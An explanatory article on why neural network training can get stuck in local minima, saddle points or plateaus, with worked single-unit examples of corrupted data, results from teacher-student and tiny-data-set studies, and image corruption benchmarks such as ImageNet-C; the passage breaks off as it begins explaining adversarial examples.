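# Local minima in neural network training, and how disruptive data can trap a network in poor performance

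## Local minima, and the ways bad data can harm a network

In neural network training, a local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a distant setting may be much better. Because training works by small changes, a network that reaches a local minimum can get stuck there. If it gets stuck at a poor one, it will keep performing poorly however long training continues.

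Disruptive data means inputs or labels that make a network worse, such as corrupted images, wrong labels, deliberately altered inputs, or material unlike anything in the training set. When a network performs badly after receiving such data, sometimes the data has pushed it into a bad local minimum. The network may also be moving out of a bad region slowly, and in many cases its weights haven't changed. These cases can produce the same low score, but they need different fixes.

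### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum z when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and the word "weights" usually covers both.

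Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given data. For a network that predicts quantities, a standard loss is the squared error, which is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the settings can be pictured as places on a map and the loss as the height of the ground, which forms the loss surface. This surface can be drawn for a network with two weights, but large networks have millions or billions, so for them the landscape is only an analogy.

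The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way. Grosse, in *Lecture 8*, a set of university course notes on optimisation, writes the rule in one line, which in slightly different letters is

w ← w − η · g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient at the current weights, and η for the learning rate, a number that a person chooses and that sets the length of the step. Too small a learning rate makes progress slow. Too large a one makes the step overshoot, sometimes so far that the next gradient is larger still and the weights blow up. The rule uses only the slope underfoot, and the slope carries no information about what lies beyond the next rise.

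Computing the gradient over a whole data set at every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. Grosse gives a typical size of around 100. The minibatch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one, and a single step can raise the loss. Each example also has more influence in a small batch: one wrong label among a million barely changes the full gradient, but it is one of only 100 examples in its minibatch.

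Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes the aim of optimisation, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the aim of learning, which is to do well on data the network has not seen. Training loss measures progress towards the first aim. Test loss, or test accuracy for a classifier, estimates progress towards the second using examples held back from training. The weights that minimise training loss may not minimise test loss. Some weights fit the training data as well as possible but still do poorly on new data. Such weights are at a bad global minimum, and further descent on the same training data will not improve them.

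### Minima, saddle points and plateaus

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, and several settings may tie for it. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting. It is strict if every small change to the weights raises the loss, and non-strict if some small changes leave the loss the same, as on the floor of a flat valley.

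Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the difference between a local and a global minimum with a function of one variable, f(x) = x · cos(πx), for x between −1 and 2. The function has a shallow dip near x = −0.27, where its value is about −0.18, and a deep one near x = 1.09, where it is about −1.05. A hump near x = 0.27 separates them. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the shallow dip if it starts at x = 0.2 and in the deep one if it starts at x = 0.3. The starting points that lead to a given minimum make up its basin of attraction.

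Wherever the surface is smooth, the gradient at a minimum is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss. The gradient is also zero on a hilltop and at the middle of a mountain pass, and distinguishing these cases requires the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions, and where the gradient is zero, their signs usually determine what kind of point it is. If all of them are positive, the surface curves upwards in every direction and the point is a strict local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum.

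If some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The function x² − y² has one at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and −2. When some eigenvalues are zero and the rest share a sign, the test is inconclusive and one has to look at the function itself. For example, x³ has zero slope and curvature at x = 0, but it is lower on one side of that point and higher on the other.

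Gradient descent that starts exactly on a saddle point stays there. Grosse gives the example of a network whose weights and biases all start at zero. Every unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes the same thing and receives the same gradient, so the units stay identical and no learning occurs. Practitioners routinely avoid this by starting with small random weights, which are enough to make the units differ.

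A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that training hardly moves. It need not contain a minimum. Dive into Deep Learning takes the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that older networks used in place of ReLU, and starts a descent on it at x = 4. The slope there is about 0.0013, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the first step covers roughly 0.00013. The descent can continue, but so slowly that someone who watched only the loss curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

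The eigenvalue test suggests that saddle points should far outnumber minima in large networks, because a minimum can have no negative eigenvalues. If a coin toss decided whether each eigenvalue was positive or negative, a network with ten weights would have about one minimum for every thousand points of zero gradient, and a network with a million weights would have practically none. Eigenvalues are not actually decided this way, so this is only a hint. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) tested the idea on a network with a single hidden layer, using Newton's method, which can converge to any point of zero gradient. The points with high error tended to have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, which makes them saddle points. Many eigenvalues were also near zero, which the paper interprets as a sign of plateaus around these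 points.

Large networks can have bad local minima, although this line of work encouraged the view that they have none worth worrying about. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves the claim in its title, and Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, built tiny data sets on which training provably gets stuck. Proving that such minima exist does not show whether ordinary training ends up in them. Grosse thinks the local minima that training finds are usually good enough and that plateaus cause more trouble. He adds that training rarely converges exactly to any minimum, so it is more accurate to say that a network has landed in a bad basin, which is very hard to diagnose.

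Claims that a network is "stuck in a local minimum" are hard to verify. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and few experiments come close to checking its eigenvalues directly. Most of the evidence about trapped networks comes from observing how they behave when training continues.

### Data that fools a network and data that moves it

The loss at any setting of the weights is an average over examples, so changing the examples changes the shape of the loss surface. Weights at a local minimum for one data set will generally lie on a slope for another.

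Suppose a network trains on clean data, then on bad data for a while, then on clean data again. During the bad period, it moves downhill on a loss surface shaped by the bad data. When the clean data returns, the original surface returns unchanged, but the network is at a different point on it. Some optimisers also keep a running record of past gradients, but that record fades within a limited number of steps. Any lasting damage therefore depends on which basin the network is now in and how steep the slope is there.

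This also shows why it helps to distinguish two ways data can do harm. In the first, the network has been trained and put to use, its weights are fixed, and it handles some inputs badly. The inputs may come from a different source than the training data, such as photographs from a new camera or in fog. Any such difference between the training data and the data a network later receives is called distribution shift, and the inputs are called out-of-distribution. The inputs may also be adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Świrszcz and colleagues mention a well-known case in which networks classified a stop sign as the inside of a refrigerator. The errors can be dramatic, but the network itself hasn't changed, so its accuracy returns without retraining as soon as it receives clean inputs again. Local minima don't explain these errors,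 because the weights are no longer being updated.

Bad data can also harm a network during training. Its gradients change the weights, so the network may do worse on clean inputs it used to get right, even after the bad data is gone. It only makes sense to ask whether the network is trapped in this second case. The two cases can be told apart by comparing the weights before and after or, if that isn't possible, by testing the network on clean data with training switched off. Both kinds of harm can occur together in systems that keep adjusting their weights while in use, because an unfamiliar input is also a training example.

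### One unit and one corrupted example

A network with one unit, one weight w and no bias is enough to show what can happen on the second route. Its output is ReLU(wx). The clean data follow the rule y = x at x = 1, 2 and 3. The unit has already learned this rule, so w = 1 and the loss is zero.

With clean data, the unit outputs wx when w is positive, so the error on each example is (w − 1)x and the mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 · (w − 1)², or 14/3 · (w − 1)². When w is zero or negative, the unit outputs 0 on all three examples, and the loss is constant at 14/3, about 4.67. The loss surface is therefore flat for w ≤ 0 and a parabola for w > 0, with its minimum at w = 1.

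The next example is corrupted, with x = 3 and y = −10. The unit outputs 3, which is 13 too high, so the squared error is 169. The gradient is 2 × 13 × 3 = 78. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step is 7.8, which moves w from 1 to −6.8.

This reduced the loss on the corrupted example from 169 to 100, the lowest possible for a ReLU unit with a target of −10, since its output cannot go below zero. Every negative w is a global minimum for that example, but a bad one in the sense above, because it is useless on anything else.

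When the clean data returns, the unit with w = −6.8 outputs 0 for x = 1, 2 and 3, and the mean loss is 14/3. The gradient is exactly zero. Small changes to w, such as to −6.7 or −6.9, leave the loss unchanged, so w = −6.8 is a local minimum. It is non-strict because neighbouring points have the same loss. The second derivative is also zero, so the eigenvalue test is inconclusive and one has to examine the loss surface directly. Grosse classifies units in this condition under plateaus, which is also reasonable, because a perfectly flat region is the extreme case of a plateau.

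A dead unit is one that outputs zero on every training input, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on shrinking networks by removing such units, adds the condition that the unit keeps outputting zero as training continues. Bad data is only one cause of dead units. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, lists high learning rates and large negative biases among the causes. In the example, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would have taken w only to 0.22, still on the side of the bowl. Putting the corrupted example in a minibatch with enough clean ones could also have saved the unit. With seven clean examples, whose gradients are zero at w = 1, the average gradient is 78/8 = 9.75, and w ends at 0.025, just high enough to keep the unit active. With six, w ends at −0.11 and the unit is dead.

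Once the unit is dead, several of the usual remedies fail. Raising the learning rate does nothing, because any multiple of zero is zero. Minibatch noise can knock the weights out of a local minimum, which Dive into Deep Learning lists as a benefit of minibatches, but here there is no noise because every clean example has a gradient of zero. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries a fraction of each step into the next, makes things worse. With the usual fraction of 0.9, the one bad step would keep moving w until it reached about −77.

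A dead unit can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes, according to *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020). Suppose training adds the example x = −1, y = −1, which follows the same clean rule. With w = −6.8, the unit outputs 6.8 on this example, so there is an error and a gradient. Ten steps on this example alone bring w to about 0.16, and the original three examples can then finish the training.

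Two changes to the setup give quite different outcomes. The first is gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient before each step and is a routine precaution in training large language models. With a cap of 1, the corrupted gradient of 78 is reduced to 1, and w moves from 1 to 0.9. The unit is still on the side of the bowl, and each clean step removes fourteen-fifteenths of the remaining error, so w is above 0.999 after two clean steps.

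The other change is to replace the ReLU with a leaky one, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope, here 0.01, where the plain ReLU returns zero. As before, the corrupted example sends w to −6.8. The leaky unit's error is at first slightly larger than the dead unit's, because it outputs small negative numbers where the targets are positive. But the loss now slopes slightly where it used to be flat, so each clean step raises w by about 0.01, and after about 705 steps w is back at zero. The loss is much steeper from there, and three more steps bring w to within 0.001 of its old value.

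| Setup | w after the corrupted example | Clean loss at that point | After 10 clean steps | After 700 | After 710 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −6.8 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| ReLU, gradient clipped to 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | −6.8 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 4.67 | 0.00 |

So the same corrupted example can trap the network, disturb it without lasting harm or leave it to recover slowly, depending on details that have nothing to do with the data. The column for 700 steps is the most worrying, because the leaky unit and the dead unit have the same loss to two decimal places and both curves look flat, even though the leaky unit is eight steps from full recovery and the dead unit will never recover.

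A single-unit example exaggerates the danger, because in a wide network other units can take over the work of one that dies. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) uses its own toy model to conclude that units often go silent at individual steps but rarely stay dead throughout training. The problem is more serious when no unit in a layer responds to some example, because no gradient from that example then reaches the weights below. For the networks it studies, *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) proves that bad local minima arise exactly when a data point activates none of the hidden units, and that leaky units rule them out. The theorem doesn't cover training speed, and the 705 steps above show that training can still be slow on a surface free of bad minima.

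### The recovery gap

Nobody can draw the loss surface of a real network to see whether disruptive data has trapped it, but an experimenter can train two networks and compare them. The recovery gap is the test accuracy of a network trained only on clean data, minus that of a network given the same clean training after training on disruptive data. If the first reaches 92% and the second 88%, the gap is four percentage points. A gap of zero means full recovery, and a negative gap means that the disruptive data helped.

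The recovery gap depends on how long "the same clean training" lasts. The single unit predicts a quantity, so it has no accuracy, but we can compare losses instead. A fresh unit that starts at w = 0.5 has almost zero loss after ten clean steps, so the losses in the later columns of the table can be read as recovery gaps. For the leaky unit, the gap is 5.31 after ten steps of clean training and zero after 710. An experimenter who stopped after 500 steps would report lasting damage, but that finding would only cover those 500 steps.

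For this reason, whether a network is trapped depends on the training procedure, which includes the learning rate, the number of steps, the optimiser, the data and any rule for restarting. A network is trapped under a given procedure if it ends up worse than a freshly initialised one would. The dead unit at w = −6.8 is trapped under gradient descent on the three clean examples, however many steps are taken, but not under a procedure that goes back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state) from before the bad example.

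The comparison also depends on how the fresh network is initialized. If the single unit's starting weight comes from a distribution symmetric around zero, half of all fresh units start on the flat shelf and are dead before training begins. A damaged unit compared with one of these would show no gap and wrongly appear healthy. Larger networks depend much less on a single draw, but chance can still produce a gap of a point or two, so a credible comparison needs several random starts for both the damaged and the fresh network.

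A gap also doesn't identify its own cause, so one has to check the training loss on the clean data. If the loss is high and flat, with a gradient at or near zero, the network is at a poor minimum, at a saddle point or on a plateau, and telling these apart requires more training steps or a look at the curvature. If the loss is still falling, the network is training slowly. If the loss is already as low as the fresh network's but test accuracy is worse, the network has reached a different minimum that fits the clean training data equally well but generalizes less well, and further descent won't close the gap.

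## Tiny datasets on which training provably gets stuck

The dead unit in the previous section received no gradient from any clean example. A network can also get stuck while its units are working and fitting most of the data exactly. Świrszcz and colleagues set out to build the smallest data sets that cause this, partly to help identify which data must be excluded from theorems about successful training.

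### Five points and one unit

Their simplest example has five points (x, y): (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The network has a single ReLU unit and outputs v · ReLU(wx + b) + c. Training adjusts the unit's weight w and bias b, the output weight v and the output bias c. The loss is the sum of squared errors.

At w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network computes ReLU(x − 3). Its outputs at x = 5, 4 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0, which match the targets exactly. At x = 1 and x = −1 it outputs 0, but the targets are −3 and 3, respectively. Each of these points adds 9 to the loss, so the total loss is 18.

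To see why this is a local minimum, look at the two points that the network misses. The sum inside the unit is −2 at x = 1 and −4 at x = −1. A small change to w and b cannot make either sum positive, so the unit stays off at both points and they send no gradient to w, b or v. They affect only c, and their combined squared error is

(c + 3)² + (c − 3)² = 18 + 2c².

The two points pull c in opposite directions, and the pulls cancel at c = 0. Their combined loss is therefore at least 18 at every nearby setting. The loss on the other three points cannot be negative, so no nearby setting has a total loss below 18.

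The loss is lower at a distant setting, w = −7, b = −4, v = 1 and c = 0. There the unit is on only at x = −1, where the network correctly outputs 3. It misses the targets at x = 1, 4 and 5 by 3, 1 and 2, for a loss of 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. To reach this setting, w has to go from positive to negative, passing through 0. At w = 0 the network gives the same output for every x, and its lowest possible loss is 21.2, when that output is the mean target, 0.6. Every continuous path from the setting with loss 18 to the one with loss 14 therefore raises the loss by at least 3.2 along the way, which gradient descent with small steps will not do.

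The minimum is non-strict. Doubling v while halving w and b leaves the network's output unchanged, so the minimum lies on a curve of parameter settings with the same loss.

The point (−1, 3) causes the trap. The other four points lie close to a straight line, and one unit can fit them with a loss of about 0.2. If we delete (−1, 3), the point at x = 1 pulls c down unopposed, and the loss can fall steadily from 9 to about 0.2. So a single discordant example can create a local minimum that wouldn't exist with the rest of the data alone, and removing that example lets training escape. This trap is milder than the dead unit, which stayed dead even after the corrupted example was removed.

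### Examples with more units

In the five-point example, the only unit is off at the points the network gets wrong. Świrszcz and colleagues call such points a blind spot, and they built further examples to show that a network can get stuck without one. In one, three units must fit three points on the left, (−1, 3), (0, 0) and (1, −1), and three on the right, (10, −3), (11, −4) and (12, −6). The left side bends more sharply and needs two units. The loss is about 0.17 with two units on the left and one on the right, but about 0.67 with one on the left and two on the right, which is also a local minimum. If the starting weights lead to the worse arrangement, gradient descent cannot move a unit to the other side because no downhill path leads there. Świrszcz and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens with inputs of many dimensions.

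Networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, were much harder to trap. The example that worked uses ten points in the plane, five in each class, and a network with two hidden units and nine parameters, counting weights and biases. At the local minimum, the loss is 0.578 and the accuracy is 0.4, lower than the 0.5 from assigning every point to the same class. Another setting of the parameters has a loss of 0.382 and an accuracy of 0.8. Nine parameters are few enough to compute the whole Hessian, and its eigenvalues at the local minimum are all positive, from about 0.0008 to 6.4, so the minimum is strict.

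They found the ten points by fixing the weights and running gradient descent on the data, shifting the points until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. Starting from random points almost always produced a saddle point, so they first had to work out a promising arrangement by hand, which resembles a figure eight. They suspect that nine points would not be enough. The difficulty of finding these points suggests that, at least for this small network, such data rarely arise by accident.

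Their last data set is less contrived. Its four points lie almost on a line, with the two classes alternating along it. One class contains (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2), and the other contains (0.2, 0.6) and (1, 0). Świrszcz and colleagues call it the flattened XOR, after a standard problem in which no straight line separates the classes. They trained networks with one hidden layer from random starts and counted how often the networks solved the task, comparing plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

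| Hidden units | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Extra units generally help, but some ReLU networks fail even with seven, on a task that two can solve. With three sigmoid units, gradient descent succeeds every time and Adam never does, although both train on the same loss surface, so the shape of the surface alone does not determine whether training fails. These percentages count every kind of failure. Nobody computed a Hessian for the failed runs, so some of them may have been on plateaus rather than at local minima.

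Świrszcz and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network of any size has a bad local minimum on practically any regression data set, because the network outputs the mean target when every unit in a layer is dead. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* shows that three examples are enough to create a bad minimum with almost any activation function. With one or two examples, the networks it considers have no bad minima for a wide class of activation functions. Its results cover leaky ReLU. They don't contradict the previous section's theorem that leaky units rule out bad minima, because that theorem is for networks with one hidden layer and the hinge loss, a loss function for classifiers, and doesn't carry over to other losses.

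### Networks that learn from a teacher network

We can't learn from a contrived data set how often training ends up at a bad minimum, so theorists use a setup with no bad data. A fixed network, the teacher, labels inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a second network, the student, trains to reproduce its outputs. Both have one hidden layer of ReLU units and output the sum of those units. Because the teacher provides every label and the loss is averaged over the whole distribution, there are no wrong labels or unrepresentative samples. A student with as many units as the teacher would have zero loss if its weights matched the teacher's.

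Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that bad local minima exist in this setup for teachers and students with 6 to 20 units. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each network size, looking for end points where the gradient was almost zero but the loss and every Hessian eigenvalue were clearly positive. Because an almost-zero gradient doesn't by itself prove that there is a minimum nearby, they used arithmetic of guaranteed precision to show that the loss was higher everywhere on a small sphere around the end point than at the point itself, so a local minimum had to lie inside. They confirmed nearly all of these end points this way.

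*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima. When the teacher and student each had 17 units, only 13% of 10,000 random starts reached zero loss. Most of the others clustered at a few separate loss levels. Each level corresponds to a particular number of anti-aligned student units, which point roughly opposite to the teacher units they should match.

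A little algebra shows why a unit can get stuck pointing the wrong way. ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2, so a unit pointing exactly backwards computes ReLU(−z) = |z|/2 − z/2. It gets the |z| part right and is wrong by −z, which is a linear function of the input. The correctly aligned units then shift to offset this error. Once they have, the gradient on the backward unit is zero, and turning it around would at first disturb this offset and raise the loss. Huang and colleagues found that the offset depends on units changing the size of their weights as well as their direction. These minima cannot exist if training keeps the student's weight vectors at a fixed length and perpendicular to one another, but in their tests such training was too slow to converge.

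They then gave the student one or two more units than the teacher. The table shows where the 10,000 runs ended. The columns don't add up to 100% because some runs ended in states outside these five categories.

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
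| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The benefit of the second extra unit is uncertain, because the same paper's comparison of optimisers reports a 77.5% success rate for gradient descent with 19 units, rather than 99.6%. The finding that extra units help agrees with Safran and Shamir, who found far fewer bad minima with one extra unit and none with two or more.

An extra unit helps by turning some minima into saddle points, from which training can lower the loss further. Huang and colleagues took students at a bad minimum, nudged all the weights slightly and let training continue. Students of the teacher's size returned to the minimum, but when the researchers first added an idle unit, the students moved away. Adding a unit removes all the minima with one anti-aligned unit. Some minima with more anti-aligned units remain, and according to the paper these are new structures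 that exist only in the wider network.

Minibatch noise does little to help training avoid these minima. The paper shows that, for inputs of very high dimension, training on fresh random examples with a small enough learning rate follows the same path as training on the full loss, so it ends at the same minima.

### The case that large networks escape

The belief that large networks rarely meet bad minima began with an analogy from physics. In certain random functions of very many variables, nearly all the minima have about the same low value. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* proposed that the loss of a large network behaves the same way. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) linked the two theoretically by rewriting a network as a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. In that model, the loss at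 a local minimum is very probably close to the loss at the global minimum.

The weak point is that the rewriting needs assumptions about both the network and its data, which Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) describe as very strong in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*. Świrszcz and colleagues add that most derivations of this kind fail for networks and data sets of finite size, and that the spin-glass paper acknowledged its assumptions were unrealistic. So this work explains how a large network could avoid bad minima, but it doesn't show that real networks do.

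Early experiments supported the same view. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. They found no significant obstacle in any of several networks that were state of the art at the time. This is good evidence about training runs that succeeded, but weaker evidence about runs that fail or about better solutions off the line.

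*Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2017) examined when minima that misclassify a fixed share of the training data take up exponentially less of weight space than minima that misclassify none. Volume is only a stand-in for the chance that training ends at a bad minimum, which the paper describes as the ideal quantity to measure.

Theorems about very wide networks need fewer assumptions about randomness. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, study networks with sigmoid-like units in which one layer has at least as many units as training examples. Earlier work had shown that almost every local minimum in such a network is global. They prove that local minima that are not global can exist however wide the network is. They also prove that, if layer widths never increase after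 the wide layer, each of these minima is connected to a point of lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases.

They illustrate this with the function x²(1 − y²). Along the line x = 0, every point with y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value 0. Moving along this line leaves the value unchanged, and once y exceeds 1, changing x lowers it. Gradient descent won't move along the line because the slope there is zero, though minibatch noise may eventually carry it past y = 1. The width requirement is also severe, since a million training images would need a layer of a million units.

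Adding units may not remove a bad local minimum when the number of examples is unlimited. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which every student with three or more units has a bad local minimum. The extra units in a wider student can duplicate existing ones, so it computes the same function as the narrow one. This doesn't conflict with the theorems on very wide networks, because the loss here averages over infinitely many inputs, and no layer can have that many units.

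They also found that adding a skip connection, a direct route past one or more layers, removes the minimum. Theirs adds a learned linear function of the input to the output. This could help because the backward unit's error is linear, so the skip connection can correct it without turning the unit round. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no bad minima with non-negative output weights remain if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's units have weight vectors that all lie in one plane. AI systems generated the proofs, and a proof-checking program verified them. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and does not establish whether gradient descent reaches the solution, or how fast.

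A loss surface can be practically impossible to descend even if it has no bad minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* using tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. Every local minimum of these networks is global, provided that the network represents its current function with the smallest possible weights. The networks can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd. But gradient descent cannot, in general, learn parity functions in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of inputs.

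They suggest that extremely flat saddle points are the cause. For parity on n inputs, they describe a half-learned state from which moving a small distance d can lower the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). With 32 inputs the exponent is 17, so a move of 0.1 can lower the loss by at most that constant times 10⁻¹⁷. They prove that this saddle point exists, but not that it makes parity hard to learn. They chose parity because it is hard, and ordinary tasks may have no such obstacle.

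### Networks of practical size

In *Stuck in a What?* (2016), Lipton tracked a network's weights during training and found that they may still be moving a long way through flat regions after the loss seems to have settled.

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) identifies one structure that produces this appearance. Two units develop almost identical incoming weights, while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. Together they compute a large multiple of the tiny difference between their activations. This approximates the slope of the activation function, which neither unit could compute alone. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to be at a flat local minimum.

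Small networks with up to three hidden layers often reached these channels from standard random starts, and did so more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so a network whose parameters are still moving along a channel may perform no worse than one that has stopped at a minimum.

The evidence leaves much unknown about networks with billions of weights. In small networks, a few extra units usually make bad minima much easier to avoid. The teacher-student experiments define extra units as those beyond the number in the teacher, but this measure has no direct counterpart in practice, because nobody knows how many units it would take to represent, say, the rule that links photographs to their labels. When practitioners call a network overparameterised, they usually mean that it has more weights than training examples, which is a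 different comparison. The proofs that cover large networks assume either extreme width or a kind of randomness that real networks lack.

The data may matter as much as the network's size. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) found that the loss surface was simple when training data was plentiful for the problem, but that local optima could become very numerous when it was scarce. Świrszcz and colleagues hypothesized that training behaves well only because of structure in the data people usually train on. If they are right, large networks' success on ordinary data is a poor guide to how they will perform on corrupted data, and finding out requires training them on it.

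## Corrupted and adversarial images shown to a network that no longer learns

Bad inputs do no lasting damage to a network whose weights are fixed, and local minima do not cause its errors. If an image classifier gets 76% of clean photographs right but only 40% of foggy ones, its accuracy returns to 76% when the photographs are clean again, so the recovery gap is zero without any retraining.

The errors come from what the network learned to respond to during training. This case is a useful baseline because the bad data changes the weights in most of the later ones.

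### Fog, blur and noise

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers commonly test classifiers on 1,000 of its classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a corrupted copy of its validation images called ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
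- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, making 75 corruptions in all. Researchers are supposed to keep them out of the training data, because the benchmark measures how a network performs on defects it was not trained on.

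Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark scores each network against AlexNet, an older classifier. For each corruption type c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. If a network's error rates on fog add up to 210 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 300, its corruption error for fog is 70%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. An mCE of 70 therefore doesn't mean that the network gets 70% of images wrong.

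A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on everything. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error first, so that it compares only how much worse the two networks get. These are some of the original results:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
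| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images because it was more accurate on clean images to begin with. Corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. The ResNeXt networks did become more robust, apart from any gain in clean accuracy, and the larger one improved more.

These failures happen partly because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. If fur texture identifies a cat in the training photographs as well as the outline does, the loss does not favor the outline. Blur removes the texture and noise covers it with false detail, but a person can still see the outline. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Geirhos and colleagues for the finding that a bias towards texture makes networks especially sensitive to blur.

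Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a remedy proposed by Geirhos and colleagues, which adds training images repainted in other styles to make texture a less reliable guide to the label. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Most of the error remained, so reliance on texture is probably only part of the explanation.

Newer networks do much better on corrupted images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured the share of correct answers that 36 image models lose when the images change. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 lost 39.3%, while DINOv2-G, a large model trained on a curated collection of unlabelled images, lost 9.6%. Its successor's developers report in *DINOv3* (2025) that the new model does better still, with the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models they compare.

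Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, averaged only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. It scored 55.0% on brightness changes and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression, and found that the models were generally not robust to them.

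Comparing these percentages across papers is not a reliable way to rank models, because the papers use different measures and test conditions. The hardest images may also be an unfair test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out severity five because corruption at that level often hides the object.

### How tiny changes to an image add up

Adversarial examples need much smaller changes than fog or blur, because an attacker chooses the change to suit the network. The linear case shows why this matters so much. Let a classifier compute the score

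s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

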